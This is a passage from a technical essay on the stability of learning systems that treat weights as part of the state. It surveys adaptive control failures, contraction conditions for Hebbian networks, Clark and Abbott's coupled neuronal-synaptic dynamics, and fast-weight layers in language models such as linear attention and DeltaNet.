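So $V$ is constant, and neither $x$ nor $k$ can run away. Since $k$ never falls and cannot exceed a fixed bound, it converges. Its rate of change $cx^2$ must then die out, so $x$ goes to zero. At that point all of $V$ consists of gain error, which gives the final gain:

$$k_\infty = a + \sqrt{(k_0-a)^2 + c\,x_0^2}$$

The controller doesn't need to know $a$. Only the proof uses it.

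This argument works because the Lyapunov function covers the joint state. Annaswamy and Fradkov similarly point out that the MIT rule reduces only the squared performance error, which in hindsight was just part of a Lyapunov function. During the 1960s and 1970s, control engineers moved from pure gradient rules to rules chosen so that a complete Lyapunov function exists.

Here the snapshot test is wrong in the opposite direction. The snapshot is unstable whenever $k$ is below $a$, but the running learner always brings $x$ to zero.

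But the proof doesn't fix the final weight in advance. With $a=c=1$ and $k_0=0$, the gain ends at 2.41 if $x$ starts at 1, and at 4.16 if $x$ starts at 3. Any gain above 1 would have been enough for stability, and the controller never identifies $a$. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the error stays small along the way. If $x$ starts at 0.001, it rises to about 1 before it falls, a thousandfold increase that is consistent with a constant $V$.

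Small disturbances cause more trouble. If we add a constant push $p$ to the first equation, $x$ can no longer settle at zero, so $k$, which can only rise, grows forever, eventually in proportion to the cube root of time. This growth is harmless in the idealised plant, which tolerates any gain, but most real plants have delays that make them unstable at high gain.

Mareels finds similar gaps in the general theorems of adaptive control. They typically guarantee that all signals stay bounded and that the controller eventually meets its objective, if the plant belongs to the class the controller was designed for and satisfies one further technical condition. They provide very little information about what happens before then, and disturbances as small as rounding errors can cause large temporary deviations. Convergence is much more dependable if the input is *persistently exciting*, meaning varied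 enough to determine the right value of every parameter. Even then, the controller can become unstable if the technical condition fails, as Mareels thinks it generally does in practice.

### When the plant model is wrong

Mareels and Bitmead, in *Nonlinear dynamics in adaptive control* (1986), took a very simple controller and gave it a plant slightly more complicated than the one its designer had in mind. The true plant is

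$$y_{k+1} = a y_k + b y_{k-1} + u_k$$

but the designer believes that $b=0$. At each step the controller estimates $a$ from the latest observation alone. It then chooses the input that would bring the output to zero if the estimate were right:

$$\hat a_k = \frac{y_k - u_{k-1}}{y_{k-1}}, \qquad u_k = -\hat a_k y_k$$

If $b$ really is zero, the first estimate is correct and the output is zero one step later. If not, each estimate is wrong by an amount that depends on the last two outputs. In Mareels's thesis, which contains the full analysis, the whole problem reduces to one equation for the ratio of successive outputs, $\rho_k = y_k/y_{k-1}$:

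$$\rho_{k+1} = b\left(\frac{1}{\rho_k} - \frac{1}{\rho_{k-1}}\right)$$

The parameter $a$ has dropped out, so the loop's behaviour depends only on $b$, the part of the plant that the designer omitted.

Mareels proves that, for negative $b$, the gain $\hat a_k$ ends up alternating between $a+\sqrt{|b|/2}$ and $a-\sqrt{|b|/2}$ from almost every starting point, while the output changes in size by a factor of $\sqrt{2|b|}$ per step. With $b=-0.32$, the output shrinks by 20% per step, so the controller brings it towards zero even though the controller's weight, the gain, keeps alternating between $a+0.4$ and $a-0.4$.

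With $b=-0.72$ the gain alternates between $a+0.6$ and $a-0.6$. If we freeze it at either value, the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.85, so both snapshots are stable. But the running controller multiplies the output by 1.2 at every step, so the output diverges. Switching between two stable snapshots can make a system unstable, and here the learning rule causes the switching.

For positive $b$ the gain becomes chaotic. Mareels found cycles of period 4 and longer, which he checked numerically up to period 55, and all were unstable. The gain stays near one cycle for a while, then leaves it and approaches another, and it eventually exceeds any given bound. The output still goes to zero when $b$ is below ½, but it diverges when $b$ is above ½. The evidence is weaker than for negative $b$, because it rests on two conjectures about the chaotic motion and on averages that Mareels calculated from long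 simulations.

Someone who knew the plant's parameters could stabilise its output with a constant gain whenever $|b|<1$. This very fast learner works over only half of that range, but it copes with any value of $a$, which no constant gain can do. Mareels argues that chaotic estimates are not necessarily bad, and in this example he is right. A positive Lyapunov exponent in the joint state means that the weights are unpredictable far ahead, but it doesn't show whether the output is under control, so an analyst has to check the output separately.

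A more conventional controller in the thesis, designed for a first-order plant but run on a second-order one, also becomes chaotic at some settings. As its settings change, it goes from a steady state to an oscillation, whose period then doubles repeatedly until the motion is chaotic. Many engineers had tried to fix such failures by adding corrections to the learning rule. Mareels found the same behaviour in the corrected versions at other settings, and concluded that choosing the settings well matters more than adding corrections.

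### Bursts after a long quiet period

A controller can look settled for thousands of steps and then fail briefly and violently. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, traced how this happens in a system with only one activation and one weight. The controller has to hold the output at a constant target, and its model is correct except that a small constant disturbance $D$ also acts on the plant. Let $x$ be the output divided by $D$, let $\alpha$ be the target divided by $D$, and let $\psi$ be the error in the controller's gain. The closed loop is

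$$x' = -\psi x + 1 + \alpha$$

$$\psi' = \psi + \frac{D^2x(1-\psi x)}{1+D^2x^2}$$

A snapshot is stable when $\psi$ lies between −1 and 1. The joint system has a fixed point at $x=\alpha$ and $\psi=1/\alpha$, where the output equals the target. If the target is smaller than the disturbance, $1/\alpha$ lies outside the stable range. The learner would then stop learning only at a weight that makes its snapshot unstable.

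Averaging shows what it does instead. For a given $\psi$ in the stable range, $x$ settles at $(1+\alpha)/(1+\psi)$, and the gain error then changes at each step by about

$$D^2\,\frac{(1+\alpha)(1-\alpha\psi)}{(1+\psi)^2}$$

When $\alpha$ is between −1 and 1, this is positive throughout the stable range, so $\psi$ rises slowly until it reaches 1. With a target of zero and $D^2 = 0.005$, $\psi$ takes about 470 steps to go from 0 to 1.

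When $\psi$ exceeds 1, the snapshot is unstable and the output grows exponentially, changing sign at every step. This growth eventually leads to an update that makes the learner stable again. Suppose $x$ has reached 100 with $\psi=1.5$. The next update reduces $\psi$ to about 0.04. The output still jumps to −149, but returns to about 7 one step later. The learner is now stable with a small output, and the slow drift begins again. España and Praly call this pattern intermittency. The bursts are very short compared with the quiet periods between them.

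They distinguish three regimes, for small disturbances:

| Target divided by disturbance, $\alpha$ | Fixed point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 or below −1 | Stable | Output settles on the target, probably from every start; no recurring bursts |
| Between 0 and 1 | Unstable in one direction | Bursts may occur, but probably die away into a stable two-step cycle |
| Between −1 and 0, or exactly 0 | Unstable | Bursts or other oscillations continue, and some trajectories grow without limit |

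The word "probably" marks conjectures that their simulations support. Trouble can arise under quite ordinary conditions, since a regulator that holds something at zero against a small disturbance falls in the last row. Because only the ratio matters, reducing the disturbance does not necessarily move the learner to a safer row, but it does slow the drift. With $D^2$ a hundred times smaller, the drift takes about 47,000 steps, and a 10,000-step test that began with an accurate gain would show nothing wrong. An analyst has a better chance of catching the problem by plotting the snapshot's eigenvalue over the run and checking whether it is approaching the edge of the stable range.

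A common remedy is a *dead zone*, which switches learning off while the error is small. España and Praly show that a gain that starts in the stable range is guaranteed to stay there only if the dead zone is at least as wide as the sum of the magnitudes of the target and the disturbance. The designer must therefore know an upper limit on the disturbance and accept errors as large as the target itself.

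An X-15 rocket plane with an autopilot that adjusted its own gains crashed on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, after an electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload. When the plane came out of its spin, the adaptive system went into a sustained oscillation, which stopped it from lowering its pitch gain as the air grew denser, and the plane broke up. Although people often cite the accident as a failure of adaptive control, it is poor evidence that adaptation caused the initial loss of control. It does show that an adaptive system can fail to adjust a gain when the adjustment is most needed.

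### Contraction

The controllers so far had one or two adjustable numbers. For a network with many weights, a Lyapunov function is usually hard to find, and one may not even know where the fixed points are. *Contraction* avoids both difficulties. A system is contracting at rate $\gamma$ if any two of its trajectories, given the same inputs, approach each other exponentially:

$$\lVert s_1(t)-s_2(t)\rVert \le e^{-\gamma t}\,\lVert s_1(0)-s_2(0)\rVert$$

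The inputs may vary with time, and the starting states may be far apart.

Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2022), in *Modeling and Contractivity of Neural-Synaptic Networks with Hebbian Learning*, give conditions under which neurons and synapses together have this property. In their main model,

$$\dot{x}_i = -c_n x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + u_i$$

$$\dot{W}_{ij} = H_{ij}\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_j) - c_s W_{ij} + \bar u_{ij}$$

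Each neuron's state $x_i$ decays at rate $c_n$, and each synapse decays at rate $c_s$. The constants $H_{ij}$ set how strongly joint activity changes each connection. They can be negative, in which case joint activity lowers the weight. The inputs $u_i$ act on neurons and the inputs $\bar u_{ij}$ on synapses. Centorrino and colleagues assume that the inputs are bounded, that $\phi$ lies between 0 and a maximum $\phi_{\max}$, and that its slope lies between 0 and 1. They do not assume timescale separation, so synapses may change as fast as neurons.

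Let $N$ be the largest number of connections into any neuron, $h$ the largest magnitude among the $H_{ij}$, and $\bar u$ the bound on the synaptic inputs. The proof first shows that the synaptic decay confines every weight, in the long run, to magnitudes of at most

$$w_{\max} = \frac{h\phi_{\max}^2+\bar u}{c_s}$$

Inside those limits, it replaces the large joint Jacobian by a matrix with only four entries:

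$$\begin{pmatrix} N w_{\max} - c_n & N\phi_{\max}\\ 2h\phi_{\max} & -c_s\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries bound how strongly neurons and synapses damp their own disturbances. The other two bound how strongly each group disturbs the other. The joint system is contracting if both eigenvalues of this small matrix are negative, which is the case when

$$c_nc_s > 3Nh\phi_{\max}^2 + N\bar u$$

The joint analysis requires a stricter condition than an analysis of snapshots. For the snapshots to be contracting, only the top-left entry has to be negative, which requires $c_nc_s > Nh\phi_{\max}^2 + N\bar u$. The running learner's condition adds $2Nh\phi_{\max}^2$ to the right-hand side to account for the influence of neurons and synapses on each other during learning. Without synaptic inputs, its lower bound on $c_nc_s$ is three times the one for the snapshots.

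If a network passes the test, the effect of its initial state decays exponentially. Under constant input, the network converges to the same equilibrium from every starting state, and under periodic input it settles into a cycle with the same period as the input. Bounded disturbances have bounded effects. The test takes little computation, since it needs only six numbers however large the network is.

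The condition is hard to meet, though. With no synaptic inputs, it amounts to $Nw_{\max} < c_n/3$, so a neuron's incoming connections must sum to less than a third of its decay rate even if they all reach maximum strength. If a neuron has a thousand incoming connections, each must be very weak. A learner whose weights do not decay cannot meet the condition, because $c_s$ is zero. Centorrino and colleagues also analyse a version of Oja's rule, under which some synapses grow at the expense of others, and its condition is even stricter.

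Their numerical example has six neurons and six synapses, with $N=2$, $h=1$, $\phi_{\max}=1$ and $\bar u=1.5$. They chose decay rates of 3.6 and 3.2, whose product of 11.52 exceeds the required 9. The theory guarantees a contraction rate of at least 0.54, and they measured 4.10 in simulation. They conclude from the gap that the guarantee is conservative. It surely is, but 4.10 can't be the worst-case rate if no neuron feeds itself, because the slowest direction in the joint state then can't shrink faster than the average decay rate of the twelve variables, which is 3.4. If each neuron had up to four incoming connections instead of two, the required product would be 18 and the same decay rates would no longer pass. Failing the test doesn't prove that a network is unstable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

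Contraction also limits what a learner can remember. At the guaranteed rate of 0.54, the distance between any two joint states of weights and activations in the example shrinks a thousandfold within 13 units of time, so two networks that had learned different things would soon become nearly identical if they kept receiving the same input. As Centorrino and colleagues note, contraction rules out multiple stable equilibria, which the original Hopfield network uses as memories. The single-weight learner of the first section can store something because its weight can come to rest at zero or near 2.97 under the same input. It therefore cannot be contracting over its whole state space.

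## Analysing activations and weights together

The contraction test covers only networks with fairly weak connections. In *Theory of coupled neuronal-synaptic dynamics*, David Clark and Larry Abbott studied large networks whose connections are strong enough to produce chaos and whose weights change almost as fast as their activations. These networks perform no task. Clark and Abbott added a simple learning rule to a random network that physicists already understood, so any new behaviour must come from the learning.

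In most earlier models, the weights changed more slowly than the activations or not at all. Penney, Coolen and Sherrington (1993) studied fast units joined by slowly changing couplings, and the classical theory of memory networks holds the weights constant while the network recalls a memory. There were exceptions, such as Dong and Hopfield's 1992 network, which Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli (2025) identify in *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism* as the first recurrent network with only short-lived, activity-dependent weights.

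### The model

Neuron $i$ has an internal state $x_i$ and an output $\phi_i = \tanh x_i$. The equations are

$$\dot x_i = -x_i + \sum_j (J_{ij} + A_{ij})\,\phi_j$$

$$p\,\dot A_{ij} = -A_{ij} + \frac{k}{N}\,\phi_i\phi_j$$

Each connection has a constant part $J_{ij}$ and a learned part $A_{ij}$. The constant parts are random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $g/\sqrt N$, so $g$ sets the strength of the random connections. Without learning, the network's activity decays to zero if $g$ is below 1 and is chaotic if $g$ is above 1.

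The parameter $k$ sets the strength of learning. The rule is Hebbian when $k$ is positive and anti-Hebbian when it is negative, which means it lowers the weight between neurons that are active together. The parameter $p$ is the time a learned change takes to fade, in units of a neuron's relaxation time. Most of the results are for $p=2.5$, so a change that isn't renewed drops to 37% of its size in two and a half relaxation times.

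The joint state has $N+N^2$ components, or about 16 million for the largest networks that Clark and Abbott simulated, with $N=4000$. At that size and with $g=k=2$, a typical random connection has a strength of about 0.03, and a learned change cannot exceed 0.0005. The learned changes still matter because their contributions to a neuron's input all have the same sign and add up whenever the present activity resembles recent activity, while the random contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel. Clark and Abbott point out that an experimenter who measured single synapses could easily miss learning on this scale.

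### From N + N² eigenvalues to 2N

The Jacobian of this system has $N+N^2$ eigenvalues, but only $2N$ of them depend on what the network is doing. To see why, put the neurons' states into a vector $x$ and the $S=N^2$ learned weights into a vector $a$:

$$\dot x = F(x,a), \qquad p\,\dot a = -a + k\,G(x)$$

A small disturbance then obeys

$$\delta\dot x = F_x\,\delta x + F_a\,\delta a, \qquad p\,\delta\dot a = -\delta a + k\,G_x\,\delta x$$

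where the subscripts denote matrices of derivatives.

Consider first a disturbance that changes only the weights and leaves every neuron's total input unchanged, so $\delta x=0$ and $F_a\,\delta a=0$. The activations stay where they were, and the weight disturbance decays at the rate $1/p$, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-1/p$. In the Hebbian model, the input to neuron $i$ changes by $\sum_j \delta A_{ij}\phi_j$. Setting this to zero puts one constraint on the neuron's $N$ incoming weights and leaves $N-1$ free directions. With $N$ neurons, that makes $N^2-N$ eigenvalues at $-1/p$.

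For any other eigenvalue $\lambda$, the weight equation gives

$$\delta a = \frac{k}{1+p\lambda}\,G_x\,\delta x$$

so the disturbance to the activations completely determines the disturbance to the weights. Substituting this into the first equation leaves a problem of size $N$:

$$\big[(1+p\lambda)(\lambda I - F_x) - k\,F_aG_x\big]\,\delta x = 0$$

Because $\lambda$ appears squared, the determinant is a polynomial of degree $2N$, which supplies the remaining $2N$ eigenvalues. Clark and Abbott obtain the same ones from an ordinary matrix with $2N$ rows:

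$$\begin{pmatrix} F_x & F_aG_x\\[2pt] \frac{k}{p}I & -\frac1p I\end{pmatrix}$$

For a network of 1,000 neurons, this replaces a matrix with 1,001,000 rows by one with 2,000.

The derivation applies to learning rules other than the Hebbian one, provided that there are more weights than neurons, the activations alone drive the weights, and every weight decays at the same rate. For example, the rule can multiply any function of one neuron's output by any function of the other's. If each weight has its own decay rate, the large group of identical eigenvalues spreads out. The reduction also fails if the update depends on the weights themselves, as in Oja's rule and in backpropagation, which passes errors back through the weights.

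A special case that Clark and Abbott solve exactly makes the count concrete. With no random connections ($g=0$), fixed points other than silence first appear at $k=2.02$, where every neuron's state is $+1.42$ or $-1.42$. For 1,000 neurons and $p=2.5$, their formulas give:

| Eigenvalue | Number |
|---|---|
| −0.4, which is $-1/p$ | 999,000 |
| −1.17 | 999 |
| −0.23 | 999 |
| −1.07 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |

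The running learner is on the edge of instability because it has a single zero eigenvalue. If we freeze the weights at the same point, the eigenvalues of $F_x$ are $-1$ and $-2/3$, so the snapshot looks comfortably stable.

### One typical neuron

The eigenvalues describe the network near one state at one moment. Clark and Abbott study its behaviour over time with *dynamical mean-field theory*, which replaces the network with a single typical neuron whose input has the same statistics as the output of the neurons around it.

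The weights can be eliminated exactly, because the learning rule is simple enough to solve. Each $A_{ij}$ is a fading record of how the two neurons' outputs have agreed in the past. Putting that record into the first equation turns the learned part of neuron $i$'s input into

$$\frac{k}{p}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-(t-t')/p}\Big[\frac1N\sum_j\phi_j(t)\phi_j(t')\Big]\phi_i(t')\,dt'$$

The bracket measures how similar the whole network's activity is at times $t$ and $t'$. In a very large network with steady statistics, it depends only on the interval between the two times, and we can write it as $C(t-t')$. The random part of the input is a sum of thousands of small terms with mixed signs, so it behaves like Gaussian noise $\eta$. One equation remains:

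$$\dot x = -x + \eta(t) + \frac{k}{p}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-(t-t')/p}\,C(t-t')\,\phi(t')\,dt'$$

$$\langle\eta(t)\eta(t+\tau)\rangle = g^2C(\tau), \qquad C(\tau)=\langle\phi(t)\phi(t+\tau)\rangle$$

The second line is the self-consistency condition. The noise comes from other neurons like this one, so its correlations must match those of the neuron's own output. Clark and Abbott solve the equations by guessing $C$, generating noise with those correlations, running the neuron, measuring its $C$, and repeating until the guessed and measured $C$ agree. The solutions match their simulations closely.

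The equation eliminates the $N^2$ weights, but the neuron's next state now depends on its own past outputs, so the present values of the remaining variables aren't enough to determine it. The equation also describes only typical behaviour and can't predict what a particular weight will do. It assumes that the statistics have stopped changing, which is not true of a network that is still acquiring a skill.

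### What learning does to the activity

Hebbian learning slows the activity in a network that is already chaotic. The learned weights pull the activations towards their recent values while the random connections push them away. Slower activity leaves a stronger imprint in the weights, which slows the activity further. Anti-Hebbian learning pushes the activations away from their recent values, which makes the activity faster and partly oscillatory.

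This feedback can make the averaging method from the previous section fail. In a simulation with 800 neurons, $g=2$, $k=1.1$ and $p=45$, the network switched back and forth between a fast state and a slow one. In the fast state, the activity fluctuates quickly enough for the weight changes to average out, so the method works. In the slow state, the activity changes more slowly than the weights decay. An analyst therefore cannot infer timescale separation from the learning rule's settings alone, and has to measure how fast the activity changes.

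When $g$ is below 1, the network without learning always falls silent. Strong Hebbian learning can sustain chaos there, although the silent state remains stable. The activity sustains itself through the feedback it creates in the weights, but only if it is fairly strong. This chaos is easy to miss because the Jacobian at the silent state has no unstable eigenvalue, and simulations from random starting states usually decay to silence. Clark and Abbott found it by starting with $g$ above 1, where the silent state is unstable, and then lowering $g$ gradually.

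In a finite network this chaos eventually dies out, but at $g=0.9$ its typical lifetime grew exponentially with the number of neurons. A large network could therefore stay chaotic for longer than anyone would run it.

To confirm that the activity is chaotic, Clark and Abbott measured the largest Lyapunov exponent with $N=4000$ and $p=2.5$, using 200 random networks for each pair of $g$ and $k$. They ran each network, slightly perturbed its state, and recorded how fast the perturbed and unperturbed copies separated, a method that doesn't require writing out the Jacobian. The exponent was positive wherever activity persisted without settling to a fixed point, including part of the region with $g$ below 1.

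Finding the whole set of exponents takes much more computation, so they used $N=900$ for this, which still gives a joint state of 810,900 numbers. They calculated only the 1,600 largest and 1,600 smallest exponents, since nearly all the others lie at $-1/p$. With strong Hebbian learning, both the exponents and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian form two bands. The fast band lies at about $-1$ and below, and its directions mainly involve the neurons. The slow band extends from about $-1/p$ to above zero and mainly involves the weights.

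In the reduced $2N$ coordinates, the weights' share of a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+p^2\,|\lambda+1/p|^2}$$

At $\lambda=0$, where a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, this is $k^2/(k^2+1)$, or 20% for $k=0.5$ and 80% for $k=2$. Only the slow band contains growing disturbances, so Clark and Abbott conclude that the weights drive the activity. They suggest picturing the network as synapses connected by neurons, instead of the usual picture of neurons connected by synapses.

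More learning does not always make the activity more complex. One measure of complexity is the dimension of the *attractor*, the set of states that the network keeps visiting. The estimated dimension is the number of Lyapunov exponents, added from the largest downwards, that it takes for the total to fall to zero. As $k$ increases, this dimension and the largest exponent rise and then fall.

The decline probably comes from stable fixed points, whose number grows exponentially with $N$ when learning is strong. In the simulations, networks with strong enough learning were chaotic for a while and then settled at one of these points. Clark and Abbott could not establish whether the largest exponent in that region is slightly positive or negative in the limit of very large networks.

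### Stopping the weights

Clark and Abbott found more direct evidence that the weights drive the activity by freezing the weights in the middle of a chaotic run ($g=2.25$, $p=2.5$) and letting the neurons continue.

| Learning strength $k$ | With learning on | After learning stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Chaos | Chaos, with no trace of the state at the stop |
| 1.2 | Chaos | Chaos around the state at the stop |
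| 1.55 | Chaos | A stable fixed point near the state at the stop |

They call the last case *freezable chaos*. While the weights are frozen, the neurons return to the stored pattern even after being pushed away from it or held near zero. The chaos starts again when learning resumes.

In this regime, the neurons have a stable fixed point at every moment, but they never settle there because the weights keep changing, which moves the fixed point or makes it unstable. Testing a checkpoint saved at any time would correctly show that its activity settles and recovers from disturbances, even though the learner was chaotic throughout. That result would not apply to the running learner, and testing more checkpoints would give the same result.

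The frozen state also differs slightly from the state at the moment of the stop. It most resembles the activity that would have followed shortly afterwards, because the neurons' activity keeps changing for a while before it settles.

Saving only the learned weights $A$ would also lose the pattern, because it depends on the random connections $J$ too. In another run, Clark and Abbott froze $A$ and then shuffled $J$, which kept the statistics of $J$ the same but destroyed any match between the two sets of weights. The fixed point disappeared and the neurons' activity became chaotic. When they turned learning back on, $A$ adapted to the shuffled connections, and freezing it again produced a stable fixed point.

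Clark and Abbott propose freezable chaos as a mechanism for working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. Unusually, the network stores a pattern by switching learning off. This version can hold only one pattern at a time, and so far it is a hypothesis about brains with no direct experimental support. *Freezing chaos without synaptic plasticity* (2025) describes how an extra term in the neurons' equations can also make a chaotic network settle without any change in weights, so freezing by itself is not evidence that a network is learning.

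### Other connections and other rules

The chaos in this model depends on the random connections. Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli keep the learning rule but replace $J$ with the weights of a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recalls one when it starts near it. These weights are symmetric, meaning that the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ has the same strength as the one back. The joint system then has a Lyapunov function:

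$$V = \sum_i\Big[\Psi(\phi_i) - \frac{\phi_i}{2}\sum_j (J_{ij}+A_{ij})\,\phi_j\Big] + \frac{N}{4k}\,\lVert A\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the learned weights, and $\Psi(\phi_i)$ is the integral from 0 to $\phi_i$ of the function that maps a neuron's output back to its internal state. For positive $k$, this quantity falls until the neurons and weights both stop changing, which rules out persistent chaos. The Jacobian still has $N^2-N$ eigenvalues at $-1/p$, because the argument for them does not depend on $J$.

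The fixed points alone did not predict what this network would do. A Hopfield network without extra learning can reliably recall at most about 0.138 patterns per neuron, and an analysis of the fixed points suggested that short-term learning would barely help. In simulations above that limit, a network without learning approached the right pattern, with its overlap (1 for a perfect match) rising from 0.46 to 0.82, then drifted away until the overlap decayed to zero. With $k$ above about 0.8, the weights changed quickly enough to trap the network near the pattern as it passed.

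Timing therefore matters. In another set of runs, recall was best at $p\approx2$, roughly when the network without learning came closest to the pattern. $p$ does not appear in $V$, and changing it affects only which fixed point the learner reaches, not where the fixed points are.

*DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity* (Hara and Kabashima, 2026) finds that, in a discrete-time version, moderate learning lets the network recover a pattern from a worse starting cue. If learning is too strong, the network stores the faulty cue instead.

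Different learning rules also affect chaos differently. Du and Huang (2024), in *Synaptic plasticity alters the nature of chaos transition in neural networks*, found that strong Hebbian learning makes chaos begin abruptly and at a smaller $g$. They also studied a rule that holds each neuron's activity near a set level, and another that feeds an output signal back into the network. Neither changed the point at which chaos begins. Their theory considers only fixed points, though they checked it against simulations. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that slow, feedback-driven learning takes a network from chaos to stability. The finding that learning causes chaos therefore applies to one rule at certain settings, not to learners in general.

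### Remembering without recurrent connections

All these networks have random or prescribed weights. Aitken and Mihalas (2023), in *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, trained networks to use changing weights for a task. Their multi-plasticity network has no connections among its hidden neurons, so it can carry information from one step to the next only in its weights. Its hidden activations are

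$$h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + (M_{t-1}\odot W)\,x_t\big)$$

$$M_t = \lambda M_{t-1} + \eta\,h_tx_t^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Backpropagation sets $W$, which then stays constant. $M$ starts at zero for each sequence and raises or lowers each weight as the input arrives. Training also sets $\lambda$ and $\eta$, with $\lambda$ kept below 0.95 in most experiments. Between steps, $M$ is the whole joint state.

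The main task was to count evidence. The network reads a sequence in which each item supports one of two classes or neither, and a final signal then asks which class had more support. Ordinary recurrent networks solve this by moving their activations along a line of nearly stable states, where the position on the line records the count. The multi-plasticity network keeps the count in $M$. The current input accounted for 87% of the variance in its hidden activations, and the accumulated evidence for only 21%. In a simple recurrent network the figures were 19% and 53%. (The two measures overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.)

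During a pause before the final signal, the activations were almost silent. The accuracy of a decoder trained to read the answer from them fell nearly to chance, then returned to almost perfect when the signal arrived. A researcher who recorded only activations would have concluded that the network had forgotten the answer.

Looking for attractors in the joint state would not have helped much either. With no input, $M$ has a single attractor, at $M=0$, where all the evidence is gone. A stability analysis would find this attractor but miss what the network computes while $M$ decays. The network works because this decay takes time. At $\lambda=0.95$, $M$ keeps 36% of its size after 20 steps, and every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the classes can still be compared until noise swamps the evidence.

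When Aitken and Mihalas trained networks on a second counting task, the multi-plasticity network lost much less accuracy on the first task than a gated recurrent network did. They attribute the difference to the multi-plasticity network's attractor, which is the same for every task, whereas the recurrent network's line of states had turned by an average of 23 degrees. The recurrent networks performed slightly better with noisy input. On 19 other tasks from neuroscience, the two kinds of network performed about equally well.

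### What random networks leave out

Clark and Abbott's network has no data, no errors to correct and no goal, so we can't use its behaviour to predict whether a trained model will keep or lose a skill. At $p=2.5$, changes to its weights also decay within a few neuronal relaxation times, and Clark and Abbott acknowledge that the model has no mechanism for long-term memory. By contrast, a deployed model that keeps learning is supposed to retain changes over millions of steps.

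The mathematics also relies on randomness, because the input from other neurons behaves like Gaussian noise when the connections $J_{ij}$ are independent. Training makes weights depend on one another and on the data. Such structure can make a large difference, as in the Hopfield example, where symmetric weights eliminate the chaos under the same learning rule. The boundaries Clark and Abbott found in $g$ and $k$ should not be read as limits for a trained model, which has no single number corresponding to $g$.

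The paper's methods carry over to trained networks better than its numerical results do. The eigenvalue reduction is exact for trained weights, provided the learning rule has the required form. Two of the experiments work with any learning rule and don't require a Jacobian. In the first, an analyst runs two copies of a learner on the same inputs from slightly different joint states and measures how fast they separate. In the second, both copies start from the same state, but learning is switched off in one. If the copy without learning settles and the other doesn't, tests on saved checkpoints will not show how the learner behaves while it is running.

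## Layers whose memory is a weight matrix

Clark and Abbott chose a simple learning rule and studied its effect on a random network. Some recent language models also contain changing weights, but their designers train the rule together with the rest of the model. Most of the weights in such a layer stay constant after training. For every token, these *slow weights* compute a change to a second set, the *fast weights*, which serve as the layer's memory of the text so far. The layer carries the fast weights from one token to the next as a matrix $S$, whereas an ordinary recurrent layer carries a vector of activations. Designers therefore already describe these layers as fixed systems with weights in the state.

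### From fast weight programmers to linear attention

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the idea back to McCulloch and Pitts, who suggested in 1943 that recurrent circuits could substitute for changeable synapses. In the 1980s, several researchers proposed networks with both slow and fast weights, but none had a way to learn how the fast weights should change. Schmidhuber introduced one in 1991 with the *fast weight programmer*, in which a network trained by gradient descent generates the weight changes of another.

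A weight matrix has too many entries for a network to output them one by one. In Schmidhuber's 1992 version, the slow network outputs two short vectors, and their products give the change to every entry. In today's notation, for an input $x$,

$$q = W_Qx, \qquad k = W_Kx, \qquad v = W_Vx$$

$$S' = S + vk^{\mathsf T}, \qquad y = S'q$$

Engineers call $k$ the key, $v$ the value and $q$ the query. The layer stores $v$ under $k$. A later query equal to $k$ retrieves $v$ if $k$ has length 1 and nothing else in $S$ interferes.

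A transformer's attention layer computes the same three vectors. It compares the query with every cached key and uses a function called softmax to turn the comparisons into proportions that sum to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these proportions. Without softmax, the output is

$$y = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\mathsf T}q) = \Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)q = Sq$$

In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues published a recurrent form of this kind that replaced softmax with a simpler function. Such layers are now called *linear attention*. In 2021, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out that these layers are fast weight programmers.

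The equation above lets an analyst replace a cache that grows with every token with a matrix of constant size, without losing anything. This reduction of the state meets Spivak's criterion for a smaller description because the outputs stay the same and the result is the same whether the sum is formed before or after adding a token.

A head is one of the units that work in parallel within a layer. In a head of width 128, $S$ holds $128\times128=16{,}384$ numbers, whereas a recurrent layer with a vector state of the same width would hold 128. An attention cache adds 256 numbers per token in each head, so it is larger than $S$ after 64 tokens. A layer with 32 such heads has 524,288 numbers in its matrices, however long the text is. Many of these layers also mix each token with the few before it, so their state also includes the stored inputs from those earlier tokens.

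This saving reduces precision. Softmax attention can pick one item out of a very large cache, and Irie and Gershman report that transformers still outperform fast weight programmers by a large margin on tasks that require exact retrieval. Many current models therefore combine both kinds of layer.

### The delta rule

The additive rule never checks what $S$ already contains. If it stores the same pair twice, the key returns $2v$. DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects this with a learning rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. We can derive it by treating storage as a small learning problem. The matrix should return $v$ when it receives $k$, so its squared error is

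$$\ell(S) = \tfrac12\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2$$

The gradient with respect to $S$ is $(Sk-v)k^{\mathsf T}$. One step of gradient descent with step size $b$ gives

$$S' = S - b\,(Sk-v)k^{\mathsf T} = S\,(I - b\,kk^{\mathsf T}) + b\,vk^{\mathsf T}$$

The slow weights compute $b$ as well as $k$ and $v$, so the layer can learn a lot from one token and hardly anything from the next. If the key $k$ has length 1, the new matrix returns $(1-b)Sk + bv$ for it. When $b=1$, it returns $v$, whatever it returned before.

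Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet has consistently outperformed the additive rule, in tasks that include language modelling, games and image generation. (Irie helped to design DeltaNet.)

### Forgetting and stability

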